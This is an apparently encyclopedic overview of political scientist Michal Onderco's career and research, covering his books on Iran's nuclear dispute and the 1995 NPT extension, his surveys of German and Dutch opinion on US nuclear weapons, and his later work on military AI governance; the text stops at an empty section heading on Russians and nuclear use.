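# Michal Onderco: career and research, from nuclear nonproliferation to military AI

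## Education, university posts and research subjects

Michal Onderco is a political scientist and Professor of International Relations at Erasmus University Rotterdam in the Netherlands. He studies how states cooperate, or fail to, over dangerous weapons. Most of his work is about the diplomacy of treaties that restrict nuclear weapons, the American nuclear bombs in Europe, and what citizens and politicians think of both. Around 2020 he also began to present research on newer military technologies. His recent papers in that area deal with military AI, which armed forces use for tasks from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting.

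Nuclear nonproliferation and military AI both fall within Onderco's main interest, which, according to the University of St. Gallen's *European Nuclear Study Group* page, is the origins and workings of the institutions that govern international security. States have been building such institutions for nuclear weapons since the 1950s but have barely started for military AI. Researchers of nuclear diplomacy usually ask who sets the agenda, in which forum, and which states stay away, and these questions are open for military AI too.

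### Education and posts

Onderco took his BA at Jacobs University Bremen, in Germany, according to Belgrade Security Forum's *Michal Onderco*. He then studied in Paris and Amsterdam. Peace Research Center Prague's *Michal Onderčo* lists his subjects across the three cities as international politics, history and international law. His legal studies included an LLM, a master's degree in law, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Clingendael Spectator's *Michal Onderco* gives the degree's full title as Law and Politics of International Security.

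He was a PhD fellow at the same university from 2010 and received his doctorate in political science in 2014. He spent 2012-2013 in New York as a Fulbright visiting researcher at Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies. He also held short fellowships at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, the University of Pretoria in South Africa and the United Service Institution of India, which his profiles list without dates. The choice of countries fits his first book, published in 2015, which is about how India, Brazil and South Africa dealt with the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

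After his doctorate, Onderco spent a year (2014-2015) as a postdoctoral Max Weber Fellow at the European University Institute in Florence, then moved to Rotterdam. Waseda Institute for Advanced Study's *ONDERCO, Michal* lists him there as assistant professor from 2015, associate professor from 2020 and full professor from 2022. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Michal Onderco appointed to the Chair International Relations* dates the last promotion to 1 July 2022. Older biographies still online give his previous ranks, with the Prague and Clingendael pages listing him as associate professor and European University Institute's *Onderco, Michal* as assistant professor.

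Onderco made two longer stays abroad during his Rotterdam years. From October 2018 to June 2019 he held a junior faculty fellowship at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, funded by the MacArthur Foundation. Erasmus University Rotterdam announced that he would work there on the politics of nonproliferation diplomacy, which is also the subject of his second book, *Networked Nonproliferation*. In 2022-2023 he was a visiting researcher at Waseda University in Tokyo, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Erasmus University Rotterdam*. His seminar there, announced in the Waseda Institute for Advanced Study's *WIAS Visiting Researcher Seminar*, was about how Russia's invasion of Ukraine had affected European opinion on nuclear weapons.

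Waseda's profile also lists a habilitation in political science from Sciences Po in Paris, without a year. A habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate in several European countries. In France it entitles the holder to supervise doctoral theses (a political scientist's own page at the University of Lille, *Possibilité de suivi de thèse / supervision of doctoral theses*).

Onderco formally accepted his chair in a public lecture, as new professors in the Netherlands do, on 8 December 2023. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Inaugural Lecture Dr. M. (Michal) Onderco* (2023) gave its title as "Nuclear Weapons and Democratic Policy-Making in the 21st Century". The lecture addressed the Netherlands' contribution to NATO's nuclear mission, which most Dutch people dislike. According to the university's summary, *How to increase democratic legitimacy in nuclear weapons deployment*, he described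 leaders as under pressure both to do what the public wants and to do what they consider responsible, which includes keeping promises to allies. He argued that leaders can easily put responsibility first in nuclear policy because experts make it far from public view and few people pay attention. He also went through ways leaders could make the existing policy more legitimate, and did not conclude that they may ignore the public.

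Onderco's current profile at Erasmus University Rotterdam lists his outside roles. He is an associate editor of the *Journal of International Relations and Development* (January 2025 to January 2028) and has a research affiliation and an advisory board seat at the Prague peace research centre (March 2025 to March 2028). In September 2026 he joined the board of a doctoral programme in security studies at Genoa. Two shorter appointments end in December 2026, one on the social sciences council of the Slovak Research and Development Agency and one on an assessment panel of the Volkswagen Stiftung, a German research foundation. In 2020 he began editing a Palgrave Macmillan book series on Central and Eastern European perspectives on international relations, and he was still editing it when he became full professor.

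Some of his work is closer to policy. He belongs to the European Nuclear Study Group, which the Munich Security Conference set up in 2024 with the Hertie School in Berlin and the University of St. Gallen. He and ten others wrote the group's report, *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (Bunde, Davis and colleagues, 2026). It compares five options for Europe, including continued reliance on the United States, new national nuclear arsenals and a purely conventional defence. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *European Experts Call for Urgent Action to Maintain Nuclear Deterrence in Europe*, the group found no good way for Europe to assure deterrence with less American support and endorsed no single option.

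### Nuclear weapons: the treaties and the bombs in Europe

Erasmus divides Onderco's research into nuclear governance, the domestic politics of foreign and security policy, and emerging technologies. The nuclear research is the oldest and largest of the three, and it is hard to follow without knowing about two treaties and one military arrangement.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, has been in force since 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone else. All other members promise never to acquire them, and accept international inspections to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment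 to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, which binds every member but matters most for the five. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so there are now nine nuclear-armed states. The states without weapons have complained for decades that they kept their side of the bargain and the five did not, and recent figures lend support to their complaint. In *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*, the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans (2026) grants that Washington and Moscow cut their stockpiles dramatically after the Cold War, but he counts more than 12,200 remaining warheads and finds that every nuclear-armed state is now modernising or enlarging its arsenal.

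Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, the United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in five European countries, by the usual account Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard the bombs in peacetime. In a war, the host countries' aircraft could deliver them if the American president released them. Much of this is officially secret, and the Dutch government has never confirmed that there are bombs on its soil. The arrangement's legality is also disputed, since the NPT forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes to transfer nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to receive them. The United States has argued since the 1960s, when diplomats were still drafting the treaty, that no transfer happens unless there is a decision to go to war, and that the treaty would then no longer apply. Critics think this makes the rule meaningless in the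 one situation where it would matter. Onderco's 2026 book, *Europe's Nuclear Umbrella*, is about how people in the host countries contest the arrangement.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or "ban treaty", has been in force since January 2021. It grew out of impatience with the NPT's disarmament promise. Its rules are the same for every member, whereas the NPT privileges five states. Members may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another state's, so a nuclear-sharing country that joined would have to send back the bombs on its soil. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. Supporters know this and are seeking change over the longer term. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, argued in a lecture in *Germany and the International Nuclear Disarmament Regime* that negotiating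 agreements multilaterally can change how governments behave (Fihn 2020).

Onderco has been sceptical of the nuclear ban treaty from early on. In 2017 he gave a talk called "Why nuclear ban treaty is a bad idea", and a year later he published an article arguing that the treaty was unlikely to fulfil its promise. When it entered into force, he wrote a piece on Dutch opinion for a military journal, in which he warned, according to the summary in Militaire Spectator's *Dr. Michal Onderco*, that the public's expectations might be too optimistic. He explained some of his reasons in an interview with Erasmus University Rotterdam after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He saw plenty of enthusiasm for disarmament among campaigners, but too few ideas in world politics about how to carry it out.

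In the same interview he faulted governments for hiding behind secrecy and never explaining to voters why nuclear deterrence matters. He added that deterrence had, at least partly, kept Russia from attacking the Baltic states. That claim is hard to test because nobody can observe why an attack did not happen, and the Baltic states are also protected by NATO's conventional forces. His position is useful context for his research, much of which measures public opposition to a policy he thinks governments should defend better.

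His co-authors on nuclear diplomacy and strategy have included Clara Portela and Liviu Horovitz, a deterrence specialist in Berlin. He and Portela studied how changes in the nonproliferation regime affect the alignment of EU member states. With Ulrich Kühn of the Hamburg peace research institute, he wrote a paper on how Europe organises its nuclear policies. Onderco summed it up on Bluesky as a question of who are the architects and who are the bricoleurs (people who make do with whatever is at hand).

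### Voters, parties and firms

In the domestic line of his research, Onderco studies how public opinion, party ideology, business and elite preferences shape states' foreign policy. The largest part of this work consists of surveys about nuclear weapons, most of which he has run with Michal Smetana and Tom Etienne. Smetana is an associate professor at Charles University, and his profile, Peace Research Center Prague's *Michal Smetana*, lists him as the centre's director. He and Onderco have surveyed Russian citizens and, in Germany, both citizens and members of parliament. Etienne, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, previously worked at Kieskompas, a political research institute in Amsterdam, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Tom W. Etienne*. Onderco, Smetana, Etienne and Sico van der Meer worked together on a 2021 study of when the Dutch would want to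 join the ban treaty.

Onderco has also done research in this area without surveys, including a 2019 analysis of what European parties had written about Russia in their election manifestos since 1991. He and Valerio Vignoli have examined whether a leader's ideology affects how readily a state commits to multilateral treaties. He, Vignoli and Irena Kalhousová have studied why some EU members care more than others about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and attribute the difference to domestic polarisation, demography and trade.

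His work on sanctions, mostly with Francesco Giumelli of the University of Groningen, starts from the observation that private firms have to carry out the sanctions governments announce. A bank or an exporter must work out how a rule applies to a given customer and decide how far to go in obeying it. Their 2018-2019 project, described in ISRF's *Professor Michal Onderco*, aimed to study these ordinary companies because research on private actors in foreign policy had looked almost only at military and security contractors. A 2021 article drew lessons from the Netherlands.

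### New technologies

Onderco's research on technology began with a disagreement in an expert group he sits on, which advises the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs on nuclear arms control and disarmament and meets about three times a year. At one meeting, probably in 2019, the members could not agree on whether hypersonic weapons, which fly through the atmosphere at more than 5,000 kilometres an hour, would make nuclear deterrence more or less stable. A very fast weapon leaves the other side little time to decide whether it is under attack, and so tempts it to fire early. But a country whose missiles are sure to get past any defence can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate. Onderco recalled in the Erasmus interview that he proposed to study the question empirically, and the ministry paid for it.

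The result is almost certainly the study he wrote with Madeline Zutt, then a research associate at Erasmus working on emerging technologies and disarmament. They presented it in October 2020 at a Vienna research centre, and VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020) reports that it covered AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons. Looking back, Onderco was struck that academic experts and policy officials had very different opinions on the matter. He and Smetana were measuring a similar gap between politicians and citizens.

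At this stage he was interested in how AI might affect nuclear deterrence and existing military systems. According to the 2022 announcement of his chair, AI can speed up military decisions but can also produce more errors, and this combination becomes dangerous once armies build AI into older systems. In the interview he gave the example of satellite images, where software was taking over the first round of analysis from people and, in his view, doing it less well. He was talking about the systems of the early 2020s, so the comparison may well be out of date. The concern about building AI into older systems depends less on how good the software is, because a fast and mostly reliable system can still leave officers with little time to catch the occasional mistake.

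In his papers from 2025 and 2026, Onderco turns to who will write the rules for military AI and where. His main collaborator is Mahmoud Javadi, a researcher on AI governance at Erasmus who came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and has a master's degree in transnational governance. Javadi's post is part of REMIT, an EU-funded project on technology and multilateral cooperation. The two have analysed the coalitions that form around military AI and, with Sophie Vanhoonacker, have studied why EU governments take the subject to forums outside the EU. These papers no longer cover hypersonic missiles and nuclear stability. They deal with how states bargain over rules for weapons, the subject Onderco started with as a nuclear scholar.

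## Studies of diplomacy: Iran's nuclear programme and the permanent NPT

Onderco's first two books are about regional powers and what the great powers have to do to win them over. The first, from 2015, is on the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The second, from 2021, explains how the NPT became permanent in 1995. South Africa is important in both books, but its relations with Washington are rather different.

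### Iran and three rising powers

In 2002 Iranian exiles revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear sites, and Western governments spent the next thirteen years trying to stop it from getting a bomb. In *Iran's nuclear program and the global south*, Onderco (2015) notes that most studies of the dispute were about those governments. He instead studied India, Brazil and South Africa, three democracies that wanted more say in world politics and had formed a diplomatic group in 2003.

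India, Brazil and South Africa did not act together on Iran. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs nuclear inspections, voted on Iran's conduct in 2005 and 2006. India voted with the West both times, and South Africa abstained both times. Brazil abstained in 2005 and voted with the West in 2006, but in 2010 it joined Turkey in negotiating a separate nuclear fuel deal with Iran and opposed new UN sanctions.

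His doctorate was on the same subject as the book, according to Erasmus Magazine's *It's not a good sign that the US is pulling out of the Iran deal* (2018). While still at the Vrije Universiteit, he compared rising powers' policies in a conference paper, *Disagreeing With the Hegemon*. A 2012 journal article, *South Africa's Iran policy*, poses the same puzzle as the book's South Africa chapter.

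Onderco looks at three motives: nuclear politics, economic interests and the chance for emerging powers to position themselves in the world. He concludes that policy towards Iran became linked to policy towards the international community and its tools, so a government deciding how to vote on Iran was also judging sanctions and the countries that wanted them. In an endorsement for *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Global South*, the nuclear scholar Maria Rost Rublee says the main lesson is that ideas shape foreign policy as much as material factors do.

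South Africa is the clearest example of ideas shaping policy. It had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and it supported nonproliferation, yet its officials defended Iran and played down concerns about its nuclear programme. They often recalled that the Islamic Republic had been friendly to the exiled African National Congress (ANC), now the governing party. In the chapter *South Africa*, Onderco (2015) attributes the policy to distrust of the global North, a preference for institutions with wide membership, and a belief that negotiating is valuable in itself.

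This explains what South Africa said better than how it voted. As a member of the UN Security Council in 2007 and 2008, it argued against coercive measures and tried to soften the sanctions on Iran, but then voted for them. It was also buying a lot of Iranian oil, so its economic interests and its beliefs both gave it reason to oppose sanctions, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

The dispute led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted close inspections and limits on its nuclear work, many lasting ten to fifteen years. In return, the United States, the EU and the UN lifted most of the sanctions they had imposed over the programme.

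Onderco commented on the deal in the Erasmus Magazine interview on 24 May 2018, shortly after President Trump withdrew from it. He agreed with critics that it left out Iran's missiles and support for armed groups, and called it a bad deal in that respect. But he called it a great success on the nuclear programme, because it had stopped Iran after sanctions and the Stuxnet computer virus had failed to do so for nearly ten years. He did not think Iran's conduct in the region justified leaving the deal, since Iran had behaved the same way before it.

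He expected the withdrawal to affect European companies first, because the US Treasury could stop them from doing business in dollars. The French company Total, one of his examples, did give up its Iranian gas project that summer. He also thought North Korea would now have reason to doubt American promises, and that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did.

### Why the NPT had an end date

Onderco's second book, *Networked Nonproliferation*, centres on the NPT. The treaty was originally guaranteed to last only twenty-five years because America's European allies would not commit to it permanently. The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 had no end date. Onderco writes that German officials feared the treaty would hold back their industry, and that Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an iron corset that might burst.

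Italy proposed that the NPT last a fixed number of years and then renew itself, with an exit for any state that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected the easy exit, so the negotiators dropped it and settled on a term of twenty-five years, about as long as the nuclear age had lasted by then. Under Article X.2, the members had to meet at the end of that term and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for several.

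By 1995 the Europeans no longer objected to a permanent treaty. They had American conventional arms and protection, including nuclear sharing, and many had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries that made up over half of the NPT's membership. Many of them thought the five nuclear-weapon states had done too little to disarm, and a permanent treaty would take away their best means of applying pressure. Some wanted a single short extension, while others wanted a "rolling" one, with successive periods and a chance to end the treaty between periods.

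Onderco presents the indefinite extension as a surprise, since most countries had preferred something else. This is convincing for 1994, but less so for April 1995, when the conference opened. Barely half the members attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994, according to *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020), and Western diplomats were reporting home that they lacked the votes. But a September 1995 report by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, records that people who counted the commitments just before the conference found a bare majority for indefinite extension. They also agreed that a bare majority would not give the treaty enough authority. Two things therefore need explaining: how the United States and its allies found their majority in a few months, and how that majority became a decision that nobody forced to a vote.

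### How the extension was won

Onderco's answer, in the chapters of *Networked Nonproliferation*, is that the United States worked through three well-connected partners: the Europeans, South Africa and Egypt.

The EU already favoured indefinite extension. Its governments pressed other countries to join the treaty and to attend the conference, using threats as well as inducements. They had the most influence over the new democracies of Eastern Europe, which wanted to join the EU.

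South Africa took more persuading. Its diplomats wanted a rolling extension, and the ANC wanted a single short one. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) shows that the country's leaders paid little attention until late. In late February 1995, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki met the American vice president, Al Gore. Onderco cited witnesses on the Arms Control Wonk podcast *Networked Nonproliferation with Michal Onderco* (2022) who said that President Clinton also brought Mbeki into the Oval Office and told him the extension was his top foreign policy priority. Mbeki decided that supporting permanent extension would raise South Africa's standing in the West, and overruled his diplomats and his party.

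South Africa also gave the conference something to bargain over. Western delegations had spent months on voting rules and on splitting the Non-Aligned Movement, and had hardly discussed what to offer in return. South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, proposed a set of principles on nonproliferation and disarmament by which members could judge progress. When the Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung in the conference's second week, other members criticised South Africa heavily, but its opposition prevented them from agreeing on a common position against the extension, which made their governments much easier to lobby one at a time.

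On 5 May Canada submitted a resolution for indefinite extension with 104 signatures, more than half the membership. The United States could now have won a vote, but the conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted to avoid one because it would have put the divisions among the treaty's members on record. In his text he stated only that a majority supported indefinite extension, which opponents could accept without saying they agreed. He also described the decision as taken "without a vote" and avoided the word "consensus".

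This gave Egypt leverage, since any delegation could spoil the plan by demanding a vote. In return for not doing so, Egypt wanted a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, aimed at Israel's nuclear programme. The Americans wanted Israel's name out of the text and appealed directly to President Mubarak, bypassing the Egyptian delegation, without success. Egypt then refused to sponsor a version that left Israel out. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored it themselves, although the British and Russians had not seen the text beforehand.

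On 11 May the conference made the treaty permanent. It also adopted the principles, stronger procedures for reviewing the treaty every five years, and the Middle East resolution.

### Interviews and archives

Much of this account rests on evidence that Onderco gathered himself, in a project with the historian Leopoldo Nuti. Between September 2016 and May 2017 the project interviewed 28 veterans of the conference, mostly heads of delegation or chief negotiators, and Onderco did all but two of the interviews. He and his colleagues also asked archives in Washington, Pretoria, Berlin, Brussels and Ottawa to release documents, but got only some of them in time. In March 2018 they brought eight veterans to Rotterdam for two days of critical oral history, a method in which participants discuss events with academics who have read the documents and can point out where a recollection conflicts with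 the record or with somebody else's.

The organisers, Onderco and Nuti, did not show the veterans each other's interviews, to avoid creating grievances among them. The published transcript marks two places where a participant asked to have a passage removed. Many of the documents and interviews are now online in the Digital Archive's *The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, where other scholars can check them.

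The interviews and the Rotterdam meeting revealed things that accounts from 1995 had missed. Most of the veterans had not known how little South Africa's career diplomats, many of them from the apartheid era, had to do with the ANC's appointees. The interviews and meeting also revealed that the United States had been willing to consider a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, but never had to offer it. The archives are better evidence of how much effort went into the diplomacy. Onderco found, for example, that a German chancellor had raised the NPT conference with a Pakistani leader, although Pakistan was not a member of the treaty.

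Memories are less reliable on who deserves credit for the principles. Sven Jurschewsky, a Canadian official, recalled that the idea for them came up in a conversation with the South African diplomat Peter Goosen at a pool table in a manor near Southampton, and that the two had a joint draft ready the day before the conference. Abdul Minty, an ANC appointee, answered that South African diplomats had no authority for such talks and that the principles came from an internal debate he had led. Both could be partly right, since the career diplomats and the political leaders hardly spoke to each other.

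Witnesses also change their emphasis over time. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, was interviewed just after the conference for Welsh (1995), *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*. He acknowledged that powerful countries had of course applied pressure, but rejected the idea that it had decided the outcome. When Onderco interviewed him in 2017 about how supporters had gathered the numbers, he did not think there had been any arm-twisting by that point. Other veterans had written about the events for years and had settled accounts of them. At the start of his 2017 interview, Dhanapala asked whether Onderco had read all that he had written.

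The bigger gap is in the evidence that dozens of governments supported the extension, or dropped their resistance, because of what Europe, South Africa or Egypt did. The network argument depends on this claim. Most of the interviews are with leading negotiators, who can say whom they lobbied but often can't know why a small delegation changed its mind.

Onderco is careful about this problem in *The Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the NPT Extension* (2019). The programme was a private group that Ben Sanders, a retired Dutch diplomat, and John Simpson, a Southampton academic, founded in 1986 to teach diplomats about the treaty. Onderco came across its papers when he arrived in Southampton a day early to interview Simpson, and later read more in Sanders's guest bedroom in Connecticut. They show that the group's newsletter reached 2,797 people in 117 countries by the time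 of the conference, and that Dhanapala was a founding member of its core group. Onderco thinks the group helped prepare the way for the extension, but says it is hard to find indisputable evidence that it changed the course of events.

### Networks or American power?

Onderco compares his network theory with three others. One attributes the treaty's permanence to American coercion, but he argues that the United States could never have coerced all its opponents. Another, based on the value of institutions, can explain why the treaty survived but not why it became permanent. A third emphasises fairness but cannot explain why the members passed over options that were arguably fairer. In the network theory, a country's influence depends on its friends' friends as well as its own friends. This explains why American diplomats put so much work into a few countries, and why South Africa mattered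 more than its size would suggest.

He developed the idea in a 2020 article, *Collaboration networks in conference diplomacy*. States at large conferences prefer to act in coalitions. Some are formal, like the EU, and others are informal or formed for a single purpose. Because a country can belong to several, the coalitions overlap in a network that states use to push items onto the agenda or block them. Onderco mapped who worked with whom at the NPT's five-yearly conferences. He explained on the Arms Control Wonk podcast that non-aligned countries worked closely with each other and very little with anyone else, and that 1995 was the only exception.

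Reviewers have mostly accepted the history. The US Air Force officer Craig Neuman, in a review of *Networked Nonproliferation*, found the three cases compelling but the mass of meetings and drafts hard for newcomers to follow. The main challenge is to Onderco's explanation. In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) agree that the network account fits the record well, but think the network was largely a by-product of American dominance after the Soviet collapse. Non-aligned countries could no longer play one superpower against the other. South Africa needed foreign investment, and Mexico, a leading critic of indefinite extension, had just received an American financial rescue. The Rotterdam record also contains evidence that the White House applied direct pressure, asking Mexico's leaders to silence their chief delegate and Venezuela's to remove theirs.

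American dominance clearly mattered, and it is hard to imagine Mbeki making the same choice if Washington had had less to offer, but dominance can't be the whole explanation. Craig and colleagues themselves say the United States was the sole superpower for at least two decades, yet the non-aligned bloc split only once in Onderco's data. The comparison is imperfect, because no other conference had to decide the treaty's future and Washington never tried as hard again. Still, it suggests that the United States needed extensive diplomacy and the right partners, as well as power, to produce this result.

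The Egyptian case supports less of the theory than the South African case does. Onderco and Nuti conclude that the treaty would have become permanent even without the Middle East resolution, so Egypt's cooperation explains only why there was no vote.

Scholars also disagree about how much the United States gave up. Onderco writes of significant concessions that changed the NPT regime. Craig and colleagues call them a face-saving exercise, and the Rotterdam discussions tend to support their view. The five nuclear-weapon states accepted the principles easily because the text contained no timetable for disarmament, and participants recalled a shared understanding that the commitments were not legally binding. Two of the main promises were a treaty banning nuclear tests and another banning the production of material for bombs. Craig and colleagues point out that the test ban has never entered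 into force and that negotiations on the other treaty have not begun.

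## Surveys of citizens and politicians on nuclear weapons

Onderco interviewed a few dozen insiders for his books on diplomacy. In his surveys, most of them since 2020, he and his colleagues asked thousands of people who rarely think about nuclear weapons a fixed set of questions. Many of the respondents live in countries that host American nuclear bombs. The questions cover whether the bombs deter anyone, whether anyone should ever use them, and whether they should be removed.

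### German citizens and their parliament

In 2020 Onderco and Smetana asked the same questions of German citizens and members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The polling company YouGov invited all 709 members and telephoned those who did not reply, and 101 members took part in June and July. In October YouGov surveyed 2,020 citizens. Respondents rated each statement on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know".

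In *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (2022), the two researchers tested for differences between the groups. The percentages below come from a companion article, *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (2021), and include everyone who agreed at least slightly.

| Statement about the US bombs in Germany | Members of parliament who agreed | Citizens who agreed |
|---|---|---|
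| They deter nuclear attacks on NATO | 57% | 34% |
| They deter non-nuclear attacks on NATO | 40% | 38% |
| They give Germany political weight in NATO | 53% | 37% |
| They give Germany special influence on US nuclear policy | 24% | 23% |
| They should stay under all circumstances | 42% | 25% |
| They can go if the US and Russia agree on further arms control | 55% | 49% |
| They should go without preconditions | 32% | 41% |
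| NATO could use them in a war with Russia (average of four scenarios) | 7% | 14% |

The widest gap, 23 points, is over whether the bombs deter a nuclear attack. Onderco and Smetana took it as a sign that the public is much more sceptical, but almost equal shares of the two groups disagreed with the statement, 40% of members and 42% of citizens. The gap arises because about a quarter of citizens answered "I don't know", compared with 3% of members. The two groups did differ on withdrawal without preconditions, which members rejected by 60% to 32% and citizens favoured by 41% to 31%.

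In a later blog post, *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*, Onderco and Smetana wrote that both groups believe the bombs deter nuclear attacks. Their figures do not support this for citizens, only about 45% of whom agreed even when "don't know" answers are excluded. The parliamentary figures come from 101 respondents, so each could be off by about nine points even if those respondents were a random selection.

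All four war scenarios began with a conflict between NATO and Russia in the Baltic states. In two of them, NATO would use a nuclear weapon first, either as a demonstration over an unpopulated area or against Russian troops. In the other two, NATO would respond to a Russian demonstration with one of its own, or to a nuclear strike on NATO troops by hitting Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Matching a Russian demonstration was the most popular option, but only 13% of members and 18% of citizens accepted it.

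Many members therefore believed that the bombs deter a nuclear attack and also opposed using them after one. Onderco and Smetana see this as a problem for NATO, since a threat deters only if the adversary believes it. But a person can consistently hold both views if they think the weapons exist to prevent a war and have failed once it starts. German conservatives took roughly that position during the Cold War.

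Opinion on withdrawal also varied by party. Among voters of the left-wing Die Linke, 69% wanted the bombs withdrawn without preconditions, compared with 30% of Christian Democrats. The figure for voters of the far-right AfD was 44%, closer to the Greens (48%) than to the Christian Democrats. Opinion on using the bombs follows a more ordinary left-right pattern. In *Ideology and the Red Button*, Onderco, Etienne and Smetana found right-wing voters in Germany and the Netherlands more willing to approve their use.

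The AfD figure suggests that voters can dislike the bombs for reasons other than pacifism, such as distrust of Washington or of their own government. In *Populist Publics' Affinity for Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), Etienne, Onderco and colleagues look for explanations of populist voters' opposition to the nuclear-sharing weapons.

### The Dutch and the ban treaty

Dutch campaigners often cite polls in which most people want their country to join the ban treaty. Onderco, Smetana, Van der Meer and Etienne wanted to know whether that meant joining now. In September 2020 they surveyed 1,603 Dutch adults through Kieskompas, asking them to rate five options separately. The most popular, with 59% in favour, was joining only when all the nuclear-weapon states do. Joining only with other European NATO members had 49% support, and joining regardless of what allies do had 48%. A large majority rejected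 joining only when the United States does. Only 13% wanted never to join.

The four researchers concluded that a slight majority opposed joining alone, but with a margin of error of up to 5.1 points, a slight majority could also have been in favour. Some respondents also contradicted themselves. While 59% agreed that the Netherlands should join only with the nuclear-weapon states, 48% agreed that it should join whatever anyone else does, so at least 7% must have agreed with both.

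Support for joining regardless was highest among people aged 30 or under, at 59%, and higher among women (53%) than men (about 43%). Two-thirds of those who voted for the governing parties opposed it. The condition that most respondents liked is the least likely to be met, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have vowed never to join. Some respondents may not have known this, and others may have wanted to endorse disarmament without giving anything up. The survey had no question that could distinguish between these explanations.

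Onderco himself also argues that the treaty has little practical means of removing warheads without the nuclear-armed states and their allies, all of which except the Netherlands ignored the negotiations. He and his co-authors on the Dutch survey added that the treaty has few consequences even for its members and is mainly a statement of principle. Onderco (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Europe's Nuclear Umbrella*, writes that the movement could hardly ban the weapons in Russia and China, so it settled for trying to get them out of Western Europe.

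Supporters reply that he judges the treaty by the wrong goal. They want it mainly to strengthen a norm against nuclear weapons, and the campaign behind it set out to change opinion in countries under American protection. If enough voters there found the weapons unacceptable, their governments might eventually have to follow. The treaty could plausibly matter in this way even if the states it is aimed at don't join, but only if opinion turns against nuclear weapons and stays there, and in 2022 opinion in Germany and the Netherlands moved the other way.

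### Before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Onderco, Smetana and Etienne surveyed the same Germans and Dutch people in September 2020 and June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They reported in *Hawks in the making?* (2023) that the respondents had become much more hawkish. They viewed nuclear deterrence more favourably and were more willing to use nuclear weapons, and far fewer wanted the bombs withdrawn.

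Horovitz and Onderco (2023), in *How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, report that just under 40% of Germans thought in 2020 that the American bombs in their country contributed to deterrence. Less than two years later, in 2022, around 60% thought so.

Pollsters usually measure such a change by drawing a new sample each time, but the second sample may contain different kinds of people. If its share of Christian Democrats were ten points higher than in the first, and its share of Die Linke voters ten points lower, support for unconditional withdrawal would fall by about four points, based on the 2020 figures, without anybody changing their mind. Researchers can correct for party and age by weighting the answers, but not for things they haven't measured, such as how closely people follow the news. Re-interviewing the same people avoids this problem, except when some of them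 drop out.

It also makes the estimate more precise. If two separate samples of 1,000 people show a rise from 40% to 60%, the margin of error on the 20-point change is about 4.3 points. Now take one group of 1,000 people, of whom 25% come round to the view and 5% abandon it. The rise is again 20 points, but the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25+0.05-0.20^2}{1000}}\approx 0.016,$$

which gives a margin of about 3.2 points. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The gain comes from the 70% who gave the same answer twice and so add no noise to the comparison. The researcher can also see that 30% of people moved. Two separate samples would reveal only the net 20.

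Differences in question wording matter even more. Horovitz and Onderco note that in surveys from 2015 to 2021, between 57% and 85% of Germans opposed the bombs or American nuclear protection. That 28-point spread, from before the full-scale invasion, is larger than the wartime shift. They nevertheless open their article by comparing the 85% who wanted the bombs withdrawn in 2016 with the more than half who wanted them to stay in 2022, which makes the change look bigger than it does in the repeat interviews.

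Repeat interviews can't isolate the cause of a change in opinion. The invasion is by far the most likely cause, but some Europeans may have trusted American weapons more after Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president between the two surveys. The German government had also decided to buy American F-35 aircraft to carry the bombs, and experts who favoured deterrence were getting more attention in the media.

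Horovitz and Onderco expected the shift to be short-lived. Support for withdrawal had already recovered somewhat by 2023, and other researchers had found Germans' general attitudes to foreign policy unchanged. They thought politicians would soon go back to subjects that win more votes.

### Russians and nuclear use

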